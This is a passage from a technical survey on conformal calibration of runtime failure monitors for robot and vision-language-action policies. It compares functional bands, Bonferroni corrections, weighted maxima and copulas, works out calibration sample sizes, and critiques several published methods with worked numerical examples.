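### Why the calibration episodes can't shape the band

An engineer with few episodes may want to use all of them to set both the band's shape and the quantile. Diquigiovanni and colleagues warn that this breaks exchangeability, because the calibration curves have influenced the modulation function and the new curve hasn't.

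The false-alarm rate can then be far above α. With nine calibration curves, α = 0.1 and a known centre, the rank is 9, so the third function drops no curve, and m_t is the largest of the nine distances from the centre at each step. All nine scaled deviations are then at most 1, so q is too. A new episode leaves the band whenever its distance at some step is larger than all nine, which has probability 1/10 at any given step. If there are 50 steps with independent scores, the new episode stays inside with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, so the false-alarm rate is about 99.5% instead of 10%. Correlation between steps would lower this rate, but the problem would not show up in the calibration data, since all nine calibration episodes fit inside the band.

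Reusing the calibration episodes to compute the centre does less harm. With ten episodes, each curve pulls the average slightly towards itself, so the calibration curves deviate less from the average than a new curve would. If the episodes are independent, the standard deviation of the distance from the average at a single step is 11% larger for a new episode than for a calibration episode. With 100 episodes, the difference is 1%.

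The printed formulas in *Foresight* take the mean, the modulation term and the quantile from the same n successful calibration episodes, so the theorem doesn't cover the resulting threshold. The error may be small with a smooth modulation term and many episodes, but someone would have to measure it. *ReAP* splits the successful episodes, using about 30% for the mean and modulation function and 70% for the width, but it still describes 1 − α as a target without a finite-sample coverage guarantee.

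### How large the bands are in practice

In simulations by Diquigiovanni and colleagues, the conformal bands met the 90% coverage target on average with all three modulation functions, while pointwise bands fell far short. A bootstrap band, which estimates sampling variation by redrawing from the data, came closer than the pointwise band, with coverage of 86% to 93%, but its coverage for the simulated waves stayed below 88% even with 1,998 curves.

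The coverage of an individual conformal band varied from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for samples of 18 curves, 3 points for 198 and 1 point for 1,998.

All three functions give the required coverage, so they differ only in the area of the band. In the first scenario, the curves were waves that varied equally at all times. In the second, they were sums of 13 bumps, and the height of the middle bump varied only a tenth as much as the others. The third scenario was the same as the second, except that in about 6% of the curves the middle bump varied a hundred times as much as usual. Half of each sample set the band's shape, and the other half set its width.

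| Curves | Scenario | Constant | Standard deviation | Extremes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Equal spread | 8.11 | 10.09 | 11.64 |
| 18 | Narrow middle | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.185 |
| 18 | Narrow middle, outliers | 0.246 | 0.448 | 0.505 |
| 198 | Equal spread | 7.18 | 7.30 | 7.56 |
| 198 | Narrow middle | 0.127 | 0.109 | 0.120 |
| 198 | Narrow middle, outliers | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.137 |
| 1,998 | Equal spread | 7.06 | 7.07 | 7.13 |
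| 1,998 | Narrow middle | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.117 |
| 1,998 | Narrow middle, outliers | 0.136 | 0.137 | 0.131 |

With 18 curves, the constant width gave the smallest band in every scenario, even where the spread changed over time. Nine curves are too few to estimate a shape. The third function did worst. It was meant to resist outliers, but at α = 0.1 it can't drop any of nine curves, and its bands in the third scenario were about twice as large as the constant-width ones.

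Modulation started to make the band smaller with 198 curves. In the second scenario, the standard deviation made the band about 15% smaller than a constant width did, and the third function, which drops the extremes, made it about 6% smaller. The standard deviation's advantage there doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which depends on a condition on the peaks and concerns the unusable version of the third function. The third function gave the smallest band only with outliers, and by just 4% with 1,998 curves. In the first scenario, its band was still 1% larger than the constant band with that many curves.

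The effect can be larger on real data. Diquigiovanni and colleagues also built bands for the growth rates of 54 girls and 39 boys from ages 4 to 18, with α = 0.5. Boys have a sharp growth spurt at around 13, and their growth rates vary much more at some ages than at others. For boys, dropping the extremes reduced the average width by 19% compared with the constant band. For girls, whose curves are more alike, the reduction was only 3%, and using the standard deviation made the band 12% wider.

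A few dozen recorded successes is closer to the first rows of the table than to the last. With that many, an engineer should probably start with a band of constant width around the average curve and switch to a modulated width only when there are enough episodes to estimate its shape.

### Bands with only an upper edge

A failure monitor has no reason to raise an alarm when the score is unusually low. There are two ways to turn the method into an upper limit, and they give different thresholds. The engineer can remove the absolute value and calibrate on upward deviations,

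D = the maximum over all steps t of (s_t − μ_t) / m_t,

or can build the two-sided band as before and ignore its lower edge.

In the nine-episode example, both give 1.8 because no episode has its largest deviation below the centre. If episode A had ended with a score of 0 instead of 2.0, its largest absolute deviation would be 2.0, but its largest upward deviation would still be 0. Calibrating on upward deviations would leave the limit unchanged. The two-sided quantile would rise to 2.0 and the upper edge to (2.0, 4.0, 9.0, 4.0), so a successful episode with an unusually low final score would raise the alarm limit at every step.

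An absolute deviation is never smaller than the upward one, so the upper edge of a two-sided band is never lower than a limit calibrated on upward deviations. It therefore raises fewer alarms. If scores are as likely to stray below the centre as above it, the false-alarm rate is between half of the two-sided band's error rate and all of it. An engineer who asks for 5% may get only 2.5%, and miss some failures that a limit with a 5% false-alarm rate would have caught.

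Xu and colleagues use a one-sided band in FAIL-Detect, their monitor for policies trained on human demonstrations. They compute the mean score curve and the modulation function from one group of successful episodes and the width from another, using a plain 1 − α quantile with α = 0.05. The alarm sounds when the score exceeds the mean plus the width times the modulation function. They dropped the extremes for the simulated tasks. For the flow-matching policies, which turn noise into actions, they used 224 to 296 episodes to compute the mean and modulation function and 523 to 693 to compute the width.

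On real robots they had far fewer episodes. The towel-folding band for ordinary conditions used seven episodes for the shape and 23 for the width, with a constant modulation function, in line with the simulation results above. For one spill-wiping policy, however, they used the modulation function that drops extremes, with only five or six episodes for the shape. With so few curves, it drops none and follows the outermost of them.

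Their appendix defines the deviation as the mean minus the score, which is the wrong sign for an upper limit. Taken literally, the formula measures how far successful scores fall below the mean and then adds that distance above it. In the nine-episode example, this would give a quantile of 0.5 and an upper edge of (1.25, 2.5, 6.0, 2.5), which every episode except A crosses. The false-alarm guarantee requires the score minus the mean, as *Foresight* prints it, so a reimplementation should use that form. It is unclear from the appendix which sign produced the published results.

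Xu and colleagues set the lower edge to the smallest score in the calibration data. This does not affect alarms, but it makes their claim about the band slightly too strong. They say that a successful episode's scores stay between the two edges with probability at least 1 − α, but with N calibration episodes, a new episode has probability 1/(N + 1) of containing a score lower than any seen before. *SAFE* (2025), which applies the method to vision-language-action models trained on many tasks, avoids this problem by setting the lower edge to minus infinity, and it states the guarantee as a bound of α on the episode-level false-alarm rate.

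### Bands for running maxima and for several scores

The band can be built from a transformed score instead of the raw one. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) monitors a predicted probability of failure and applies a one-sided band to its running maximum, the highest value so far. The guarantee would hold at every step without the running maximum, because the largest scaled deviation already covers all steps of the raw curve, although the paper presents the running maximum as the reason it holds.

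Using the running maximum can also bring back the weakness of the constant limit. In the nine-episode example, the running maxima at the fourth step are between 4.0 and 9.0 because they still include the high scores from the difficult third step. The failed episode's 6.0 falls within that range, although it is far above every calibration score at the fourth step. This may matter little if the score rises steadily towards a failure, but the raw score is better for detecting trouble after a difficult phase.

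A monitor may follow several scores at once, like the surgical monitor with two cameras, where separate thresholds at α each allowed a total false-alarm rate of up to 2α. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini, 2021) extends the method to several scores by taking the largest scaled deviation over all steps and scores, so each episode still gives one number. The modulation functions put the scores on a comparable scale. If only upward deviations count, the probability that any score triggers an alarm at any step of a successful episode is at most α. Each score's band is at least as wide as it would be alone, because the bands must cover all the scores together.

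In the same work, the centre can also be predicted from information about the episode, using any regression model fitted to the first group. A robot's band could then be centred higher for a heavy object than for a light one. If the episodes are exchangeable together with this information, the guarantee holds even when the regression model is wrong, although a poor model makes the band wider.

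## Dividing the allowed error across timesteps: Bonferroni, weighted maxima and copulas

A functional band controls the false-alarm probability of the whole episode, and its shape determines how much of that probability falls on each step. An engineer can instead choose an error level α_t for each step t and set that step's limit from it. The pointwise threshold uses α_t = α at every step, so the false-alarm probability over the whole episode can be far above α. Keeping it at or below α requires smaller levels, which can be chosen in several ways.

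### Equal shares for every step

The simplest choice rests on the union bound, the rule that the episode-level rate is at most the sum of the pointwise rates:

P(alarm at any step) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T,

so any levels that add up to α keep the episode-level rate at or below α. The Bonferroni correction gives each of the T steps the same level, α/T. Calibration then works as for a pointwise threshold, except that the rank at each step is (n + 1)(1 − α/T), rounded up. The argument holds however the scores at different steps depend on one another.

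The drawback is the number of episodes it takes. The limit at a step is finite only if the rank doesn't exceed n, which means

n ≥ T/α − 1.

The nine-episode example, with four steps and α = 0.2, would need 19 episodes. With nine, the rank is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, rounded up to 10, so no alarm can sound. A monitor that checks 200 steps at α = 0.05 needs 3,999 successful episodes. A limit on the episode maximum needs 19 at that α, whatever the number of steps.

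The levels don't have to be equal. With nine episodes, the smallest usable level is 1/10, so an engineer who tolerates a total error of 20% could monitor two of the four steps and ignore the others. If those were the third and fourth steps, the limits would be the highest of the nine scores at each step, 9.0 and 3.8, and the failed episode that ended on 6.0 would raise an alarm. The engineer has to pick the two steps before looking at the calibration scores. Similarly, checking a 200-step episode only at every tenth step reduces the number of calibration episodes needed at α = 0.05 from 3,999 to 399.

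How conservative the correction is depends on the correlation between steps. If the 200 checks were independent, each with a false-alarm probability of 0.025%, the episode-level rate would be 4.9%, almost the full 5%. If the same episodes exceeded the limit at every step, the rate would be 0.025%, one two-hundredth of what the engineer allowed. Failure scores usually fall between these two cases.

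### The rule in forecasting and planning

Researchers have tried the rule mostly on forecasts. A network predicts the next T values of a series, and the engineer wants an interval around each prediction, with every true value inside its interval. The forecast error at each step replaces the failure score. Coverage is the share of series that stay inside their intervals at every step, which corresponds to the share of successful episodes without a false alarm.

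In *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021) proved the guarantee for such forecasts and tested it on three medical data sets with a coverage target of 90%. They also measured coverage without the correction, allowing the full 10% error at every step.

| Data | Steps | Calibration series | Series needed | Coverage without correction | Coverage with correction |
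|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell counts | 2 | 1,823 | 19 | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Brain activity (EEG) | 10 | 3,840 | 99 | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 50 | 100 | 499 | 55.5% | 89.7% |

If errors were independent across timesteps, 90% coverage at each step would give joint coverage of 35% over 10 steps and 0.5% over 50. The uncorrected figures are much higher, so the errors in these data must be strongly correlated, especially in the COVID-19 series.

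The COVID-19 test also had far too few calibration series for the rule, so the published algorithm should have given infinite intervals, but Stankevičiūtė and colleagues report finite ones. If their program instead used the largest of the 100 errors at each step, the union bound guarantees only about 50% coverage (1 − 50/101). Correlation between days would then explain why the measured coverage was still so close to 90%.

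The rule reached robotics through path planning. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) forecast the paths of pedestrians and had a simulated robot avoid the regions where they might be over the next 20 steps. With 2,000 calibration trajectories and a target of 95%, the regions contained the pedestrians throughout in 498 of 500 test cases, or 99.6%. The robot therefore avoided more space than the target required.

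In a second test, a simulated car crossed a busy junction in 60 steps. Lindemann and colleagues divided the 5% by 30 instead of 60 because their calibration trajectories were limited. Dividing by 60 would still have given finite regions with their 1,500 trajectories, but each region would have depended on the single largest error. When the 5% is divided by 30, the union bound guarantees 95% coverage for any 30 steps but only 90% for all 60. The car broke its safety distance in one of 100 runs.

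### Weights found by optimisation

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid the union bound by reducing each series to a weighted maximum,

R = max(w₁s₁, w₂s₂, …, w_T s_T),

where s_t is the error at step t and the weights w_t are positive. If q is the conformal quantile of R, the limit at step t is q/w_t.

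This is a functional band with a centre of zero and a modulation function of 1/w_t. Diquigiovanni and colleagues calculate its shape from the spread of the curves, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues search for the weights that make q as small as possible. They require the weights to add to 1, because otherwise shrinking all of them would reduce q without changing any limit. The search uses one group of calibration series, and a second group supplies the final q, as with any functional band.

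The nine episodes show what this objective favours. Suppose that they form the first group. At α = 0.2, the search has to keep eight of them inside the limits and can leave one out. For any eight episodes, the best limits are their highest scores at each step. Because the weights add up to 1,

q = 1 / (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/h_T),

where h_t is the limit at step t. Lowering a limit that is already low therefore reduces q the most. Leaving out episode B lowers the first limit from 1.5 to 1.3, and this reduces q more than leaving out G or H, either of which would lower a limit by 1.0. The search ends with limits of (1.3, 3.2, 9.0, 3.8), which the second group then scales up or down together.

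Leaving out G or H would have given the smallest area under the limits. A preference for steps with low scores could suit a failure monitor, since a constant limit misses the most failures at those steps. But if every episode starts from nearly the same state and the first scores are close to zero, the first step will almost entirely determine which episodes are left out.

Trying every possible choice of episodes would take too long with large groups. Cleaveland and colleagues write the search as an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and prove that a version without those variables has the same optimal value. The optimisation took 0.2 seconds on average for 50 pedestrian trajectories of 20 steps.

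In that test, another 596 trajectories set q, and the target was 95%. Average coverage over 100 random splits was 95.6%, compared with 99.5% for the Bonferroni correction. For forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude over 25 steps, coverage was 95.3%, compared with 99.3% for Bonferroni. Cleaveland and colleagues show the sizes of the regions only in plots, but the regions were smaller than Bonferroni's in both tests, and the relative gain was larger for pedestrians. They attribute the larger gain to pedestrian forecasts that are occasionally very wrong. With 20 steps, the Bonferroni correction needs the 99.75th percentile of the errors at each step, and a few huge errors put that far above the 95th.

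The first group doesn't have to be large. In the jet test, increasing it from 100 to 400 of the 1,000 calibration series made the regions slightly smaller, but it also raised the standard deviation of coverage from about 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points because fewer series were left to set q.

### Modelling the dependence with a copula

A third approach is to estimate how strongly the steps depend on one another and choose the levels accordingly. The tool for this is a copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence. To obtain it, an engineer replaces each score with its percentile among successful episodes at the same step, written as a number between 0 and 1. A typical score at a difficult step and a typical score at an easy step both become 0.5. The percentiles no longer show how large the scores are, only which high scores occur together. Their joint distribution function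 is the copula:

C(v₁, …, v_T) = P(percentile at step 1 ≤ v₁, …, percentile at step T ≤ v_T).

C is the probability that a successful episode raises no alarm when the limit at each step t is the v_t-quantile of the scores at that step. The engineer needs levels v_t for which C is at least 1 − α.

Suppose all 200 steps of an episode share one level v, and α = 0.05. If an episode has the same percentile at every step, the copula C equals v, and v = 0.95 is enough. If the steps are independent, C is v²⁰⁰, and v has to be 0.99974. The union bound, which covers the worst case, gives 0.99975. With positive correlation, the required level is between 0.95 and 0.99974, and a good estimate of the copula could be used to find it.

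Messoudi, Destercke and Rousseau (2021), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for Multi-Target Regression*, applied this to tabular data with 2 to 16 quantities to predict for each example. They used one calibration set for both the percentiles and the copula, and looked for a single level shared by all the quantities. They compared three copulas. The first assumes independence. The second, the Gumbel copula, has one parameter for the strength of positive dependence. The third, the empirical copula, assumes no formula and counts how many calibration examples stay within all the limits.

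On one data set with 16 quantities, coverage averaged 17 percentage points above the target with the independence copula, 10 points above with the Gumbel copula and 1.3 points below with the empirical copula. At a target of 90%, the median volume of the prediction regions was about 130 times smaller with the empirical copula than with the independence copula, which in 16 dimensions corresponds to intervals only about 26% narrower.

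Messoudi and colleagues do not prove a coverage guarantee, and they found that the empirical copula's coverage often fell slightly short of its target. With few episodes, the shortfall can be large. In the nine-episode example at α = 0.2, the empirical copula has to keep eight episodes inside the limits. The second-highest scores at each step keep only five inside, so the limits have to be the highest scores, (1.5, 3.2, 9.0, 3.8). At each step, a new successful episode has a 1/10 probability of exceeding the limit. The false-alarm rate over the whole episode would be 34% if the steps were independent, and could be as high as 40%.

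### Two calibration sets, and a gap in the proof

Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, use two calibration sets. They estimate the distribution of errors at each step from the first set, then use those distributions to convert every curve in the second set into percentiles. They then look for the levels v₁, …, v_T, which can differ between steps, that have the smallest sum while keeping enough of the second set's curves inside. The required number of curves is the conformal rank.

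They compared this with the Bonferroni correction and the one-set method of Messoudi and colleagues at a target coverage of 90%. Each cell gives the coverage and the average region size. The units of size differ from row to row.

| Forecast | Steps | Bonferroni | Copula, one set | Copula, two sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, low noise | 25 | 97.1%, 1.20 | 86.9%, 0.63 | 91.3%, 1.08 |
| Particles, high noise | 25 | 94.5%, 5.80 | 88.6%, 4.67 | 90.6%, 5.27 |
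| Drone flight | 10 | 91.6%, 32.2 | 89.2%, 16.9 | 90.0%, 17.1 |
| Daily COVID-19 cases | 50 | 95.4%, 610 | 90.8%, 414 | 90.5%, 409 |
| Vehicle paths | 30 | 98.8%, 397 | 89.7%, 107 | 90.2%, 127 |

The Bonferroni figures in the first row come from the appendix. The main table gives a size of 1.97, but according to the appendix that figure is for a different forecasting network. With the same network, the copula makes the regions 10% smaller, rather than the 45% implied by the main table. For vehicle paths, it reduces the area by 68%.

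Sun and Yu also state a theorem that the two-set method reaches the target with any number of calibration series. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, credit the method with a guarantee of this kind. But the proof relies on ranking the new curve among the calibration curves, and whole curves have no such ranking, because one curve may be higher at step 3 and another at step 10.

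A small case contradicts the theorem. With α = 0.05, 25 independent steps, a very large first set and 19 curves in the second, the conformal rank is 19, so all 19 curves must be inside. The lowest levels that achieve this equal the highest percentile among the 19 curves at each step. A new curve stays below the highest of the 19 with probability 19/20 at one step and (19/20)²⁵, or about 28%, at all 25 steps, whereas the theorem guarantees at least 95%.

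The measured coverage was still close to 90%, probably because most of the calibration sets were large and the errors were correlated. The particle tests had more than 1,000 series in each calibration set. The COVID-19 test had only 50, and one of its three runs missed the target.

Using the same level at every step restores the guarantee. Each curve in the second set then reduces to its highest percentile at any step, and the engineer takes the conformal quantile of these numbers. This has little downside. When Sun and Yu compared common with separate levels, coverage was similar, and separate levels made the regions 14% smaller for COVID-19 cases but 8% larger for vehicle paths.

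Even with a common level, a copula may need a lot of data, because percentiles can't distinguish between scores that are higher than everything in the first set. If more than a fraction α of successful episodes reach such a score at some step, no finite limit derived from percentiles can meet the target. For 200 independent steps at α = 0.05, the first set would need about 3,900 episodes, hardly fewer than the Bonferroni correction needs. Strong correlation between steps reduces this number. A weighted maximum avoids the problem because a larger q can raise the limits above every score in the first set.

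### Later methods and failure scores

Wen and colleagues also object to separate levels, because minimising their sum does nothing to balance coverage between the quantities. Their method minimises the highest coverage of any single quantity while keeping the joint coverage at its target, which favours equal levels. It tunes the limits on one data set and applies split conformal prediction on another, so its guarantee holds for any number of calibration examples. They tested it on synthetic data and magnetic resonance images.

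Other recent work stays close to the earlier methods. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) applies the two-set copula to forecasts of vehicle paths. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), on planning a robot's path among other moving agents, uses a plain maximum of the forecast errors over all steps and agents.

*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) replaces the separate limits with a single ellipsoid around the whole forecast. In four simulated settings, with 3 and 10 steps, its regions had smaller median volumes than Bonferroni boxes. An ellipsoid is awkward for a monitor because the acceptable score at one step depends on the scores at the others, including later ones. The monitor would have to raise an alarm as soon as no continuation of the episode could place the full set of scores inside the ellipsoid.

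Stankevičiūtė, Lindemann, Cleaveland, Messoudi and their colleagues, and Sun and Yu, all ran their experiments on forecasts or regression, whereas the constant limits and functional bands described earlier have been tested on robot failure scores. The difference matters because forecast errors usually grow steadily with the number of steps ahead, so weights or levels estimated from one group of series are likely to fit the next. A failure score may peak when the robot grasps an object, and the timing of the grasp can shift between episodes. This kind of problem led Lee and Har to choose a constant limit. Limits tied to the step number have to be high at every step where the grasp might happen.

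## How many calibration episodes the guarantee needs

With 19 calibration episodes, a limit on the episode maximum can be finite at α = 0.05. But the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 episodes the engineer might have collected, and the robot runs with the limit from just one of those sets.

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

Once the engineer sets the limit, the monitor has a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of all possible successful episodes whose maximum score exceeds the limit. We don't know this realised rate exactly, but we can work out how it varies between calibration sets if the scores are continuous and the episodes are independent (a stronger condition than exchangeability).

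Replace each calibration episode's maximum with the share of successful episodes that have a higher one. Whatever the score measures, these shares are independent and spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The limit is the k-th smallest of the n maxima, so its share, which is the realised rate, is the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. Such a number follows a beta distribution:

realised rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − k, k).

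The mean is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), the same false-alarm probability that the ranking argument gives. The variance is k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

With 50 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, k is 46, so the realised rate has a mean of 5/51, or 9.8%, and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. It is above 10% for 43% of calibration sets and above 15% for 11%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of episodes at α = 0.1.

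| Calibration episodes | Limit | Mean rate | Standard deviation (points) | Rate exceeded by 1 set in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | highest maximum | 9.1% | 8.3 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5th highest | 9.8% | 4.1 | 17.4% |
| 100 | 10th highest | 9.9% | 3.0 | 15.2% |
| 200 | 20th highest | 10.0% | 2.1 | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 100th highest | 10.0% | 0.9 | 11.6% |

The mean is close to the target in every row, so by that measure the guarantee looks equally good with 10 episodes and with 1,000. Extra episodes reduce the spread, but halving it takes about four times as many.

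The same distribution applies to functional bands if n is replaced by l, the number of episodes used to set the band's width. For l = 9, 99 and 999, it predicts standard deviations of coverage of 9.0, 3.0 and 0.9 percentage points, which closely match the variation that Diquigiovanni and colleagues measured in their simulations.

### Levels that ten episodes can't reach

No finite limit meets the guarantee when α is below 1/(n + 1), and tests on real robots often set α below this value. Römer and colleagues used ten calibration episodes for each of their two real tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair, and ten false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. With ten episodes, α must be at least 1/11, or about 9.1%, so only the 10% target could have a finite limit.

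This assumes that all ten episodes set the quantile, as they do for a constant limit. If a functional band used five of them to set its shape, only five would be left for the quantile. The lowest usable level would then be 1/6, or 16.7%, and the band could not meet any of the ten targets. In simulation, with 50 episodes per task, a constant limit could meet every target except 1%.

Römer and colleagues' theorem for the constant limit includes the conformal correction, so if applied exactly, it gives an infinite limit for nine of the ten false-alarm targets on the real robots. They report results averaged over all ten targets, so their program presumably used a finite value instead. If that value was the highest of the ten maxima, the monitor had the same limit at every target and an expected false-alarm rate of 9.1%, even where the target was 1%.

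### What the small-sample correction is worth

Without the correction, the engineer takes the plain 1 − α quantile, which is the smallest calibration value that at least a fraction 1 − α of the values do not exceed. Its rank is n(1 − α), rounded up. The expected false-alarm rate can then be higher than α by as much as

(1 − α)/(n + 1).

Without the finite-sample correction, the expected false-alarm rate can exceed α. At α = 0.1, the excess is 0.09 percentage points with 1,000 calibration episodes, which is too small to notice. With 50 episodes it is 1.8 points, giving an expected rate of 11.8%. With a couple of dozen episodes and a small α, leaving out the correction can double the rate.

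Xu and colleagues worked in this range when they tested FAIL-Detect on real robots. They set α to 5% and computed their band widths using 12 to 23 successful episodes. With 23 episodes, the conformal rank is 24 × 0.95 = 22.8, rounded up to 23. The threshold is therefore the largest of the 23 scaled deviations, and the expected false-alarm rate is 1/24, or 4.2%.

The plain 95% quantile of the 23 values would be the 22nd, which doubles the expected false-alarm rate to 8.3%. Many statistics programs interpolate instead, and the usual rule puts the 95% point nine tenths of the way from the 21st value to the 22nd. A new success exceeds the 22nd value with probability 2/24 and the 21st with probability 3/24, so the expected rate is between 8.3% and 12.5%, or about 8.8% if the deviations are evenly spread.

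Under the beta distribution, using the largest value as the threshold gives a realised rate above the 5% target for 31% of calibration sets and above 10% for 9% of them. With the 22nd value, these shares rise to 68% and 32%.

Several FAIL-Detect bands were calibrated on fewer than the 19 episodes that a 5% level requires. The spill-wiping bands used 12 to 18, and one towel-folding band used 13. For these bands the corrected threshold is infinite, so any finite threshold has an expected false-alarm rate above 5%. Using the largest calibration score as the threshold gives an expected rate of 1/19, or 5.3%, with 18 episodes and 7.7% with 12. With 12 episodes, an interpolated quantile could raise the rate to as much as 15.4%.

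The appendix describes the width as a "(1−α)-quantile" without specifying which version. Xu and colleagues also varied α from 1% to 10% and found that this had less effect on the real robots than in simulation. They attribute this partly to calibration quantiles that stay constant when α is small. This suggests that the quantile is one of the recorded values, since an interpolated quantile would shift with every change in α. Anyone relying on the 5% figure would need to check which quantile the released code uses.

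*Robot-WATCHDOG*, which uses the plain quantile, describes its guarantee as asymptotic and warns that the difference is "not negligible" with the few tens of demonstrations that set its band width. Its two new tasks, setting a table and sorting waste on a conveyor belt, had 100 expert demonstrations each, half of which were left after building the detector. If that half was split evenly between setting the band's shape and setting its width, 25 episodes set the width. At α = 0.05, a new successful episode would then leave the band with probability 7.7%, compared with 3.8% for the corrected quantile.

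The correction would have changed little in the main results of *Robot-WATCHDOG*, which average over values of α from 80% to 95%. At those levels, the calibration allows an alarm in most successful episodes. The evaluation also counts individual steps, and with α at 5%, the detector flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps. These figures don't show whether alarms stayed within a 5% limit on episodes, because a few flagged steps could all be in one episode or each in a different one.

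The correction has no drawback when it gives a finite threshold. When it doesn't, the engineer can collect more episodes, choose a larger α, or report the largest calibration value with its expected false-alarm rate of 1/(n + 1). The last option is honest and more useful than stating a target that the calibration set is too small to guarantee.

### Reusing the episodes that trained the score

Many scores need successful episodes for training, which leaves fewer for calibration. FIPER uses the same episodes for both and acknowledges that it loses its strict guarantee by doing so.

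The danger depends on how closely the score fits its training data. FIPER trains one network to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network on familiar observations, and its novelty score is the difference between the two outputs. The trained network has more than 20 million weights. Successful and failed episodes of the chair task last 8 planning steps on average, so ten episodes supply only about 80 observations, and training passes over them 250 times. A network this large can match its target much better on those 80 observations than on new ones from an equally successful episode.

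In the nine-episode example, suppose that training had lowered the scores of A to I, and that new successes of the same kind scored 25% higher. New versions of D, F and H would score 10.0, 9.0 and 11.25, all above the limit of 8.0 that was set from the lowered scores. A third of the successes would then be flagged, whereas only one of the original nine exceeded the limit. Collecting more episodes of this kind wouldn't solve the problem unless it also narrowed the gap between scores on familiar and new episodes.

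For some scores, calibration is meaningless if it reuses the episodes that define the score. One of the two scores in *Robot-WATCHDOG* measures how far each object's path is from the nearest path in a reference set of expert demonstrations. An episode from that set always scores zero because it matches itself, so its score doesn't show how far a new success would be from the demonstrations. The paper therefore calibrates the detector on the half of the demonstrations not in the reference set.

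FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are too high, which offers some protection. The joint bound needs only a valid limit on the action score, which involves no training, so the bound holds even if reuse puts the novelty limit far too low. A small complication is that the action score depends on the calibration episodes. It measures how widely the proposed actions scatter over a grid, and the range of actions in those episodes determines the size of the grid cells. An engineer could remove this dependence by taking the range from other data. The argument also requires a conformal limit on the action score, and the step-by-step threshold in FIPER's main results is not a conformal limit.

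Altered test conditions may not be the only reason FIPER's constant limit and band missed their false-alarm targets. Römer and colleagues suggest that separate training episodes and a larger calibration set could help meet them. Their experiments can't separate these causes, especially on the real robots, where every test episode took place in altered conditions.

Training the score on existing data keeps the sets separate with fewer new episodes. Xu and colleagues trained their scores on the human demonstrations that had trained the policy, then calibrated on successful episodes of the policy. Because the demonstrations come from a person and the calibration episodes from a robot, the score may at most be less informative. The guarantee still holds, since it only requires the calibration episodes to be exchangeable with the new one.

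### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

An engineer who deploys one monitor may want more than a bound on the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. Under a stronger guarantee, the monitor's false-alarm rate on future episodes is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. So δ limits the chance of drawing a calibration set that leads to a rate above α.

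For a limit on the episode maximum, the engineer picks the smallest rank k, counting from the lowest maximum, for which a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) variable exceeds α with probability at most δ. With 50 episodes and both α and δ at 10%, the limit is the second-highest maximum, compared with the fifth-highest for the average guarantee. The expected false-alarm rate falls to 3.9%. With 1,000 episodes, the limit moves only from the 100th-highest maximum to the 88th, and the expected rate is 8.8%.

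The minimum number of episodes also rises. Even the highest maximum meets the stronger guarantee only if

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

At δ = 10%, this takes 22 episodes for a 10% false-alarm rate and 45 for a 5% rate, instead of 9 and 19.

Podolinsky and colleagues use a general method called Learn-then-Test to obtain such a guarantee for two error rates at once. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is a small network that reads the internal activations of a vision-language-action model and outputs a failure score at each step. They want few false alarms and early detection of at least a share β of failures. A detection is early if the alarm comes no later than the failure time, which is when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. Calibration therefore requires failed episodes with labelled failure times. Gemini, an AI model, labelled these times from video for about one cent per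 failed episode.

Learn-then-Test tests each threshold in a list of candidates against the hypothesis that it misses at least one of the two targets. It keeps a threshold only if it can reject that hypothesis using the calibration data, after correcting for the number of thresholds tested. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps meets both targets. Podolinsky and colleagues then choose the one with the highest rate of early detection. If none remains, the method abstains.

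Suppose an engineer tests a single candidate threshold, tolerates false alarms in 10% of successes, wants 60% of failures detected early, and sets δ to 10%. With 50 successful and 30 failed calibration episodes, the threshold passes if it flags at most one success and detects at least 22 failures early. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, one alarm or fewer would occur with probability 3.4%, but two or fewer would occur with probability 11.2%, which exceeds δ. If the true early-detection rate were 60%, 22 or more early detections would occur with probability 9.4%, so the monitor must detect 73% of the sampled failures early to support a claim of 60%.

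Podolinsky and colleagues tested this in 14 runs on simulated tasks with δ at 10%, pairing false-alarm targets from 10% to 50% with early-detection targets. At false-alarm targets of 15% and above, the method abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. Whenever it returned a threshold, both targets held on new episodes of familiar tasks. For comparison, a constant limit on the episode maximum always returned a threshold but met the false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs.

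They argue that a method which always returns a threshold can give a false sense of safety. That is a fair warning about how people read the guarantee, but the 57% to 71% doesn't show that conformal calibration went wrong. An average guarantee allows roughly this result. With 50 successes and a 10% target, the beta distribution puts the realised rate at or below the target for 57% of calibration sets. The comparison also favours Learn-then-Test, because it leaves out the runs in which that method abstained but counts every run for the constant limit.

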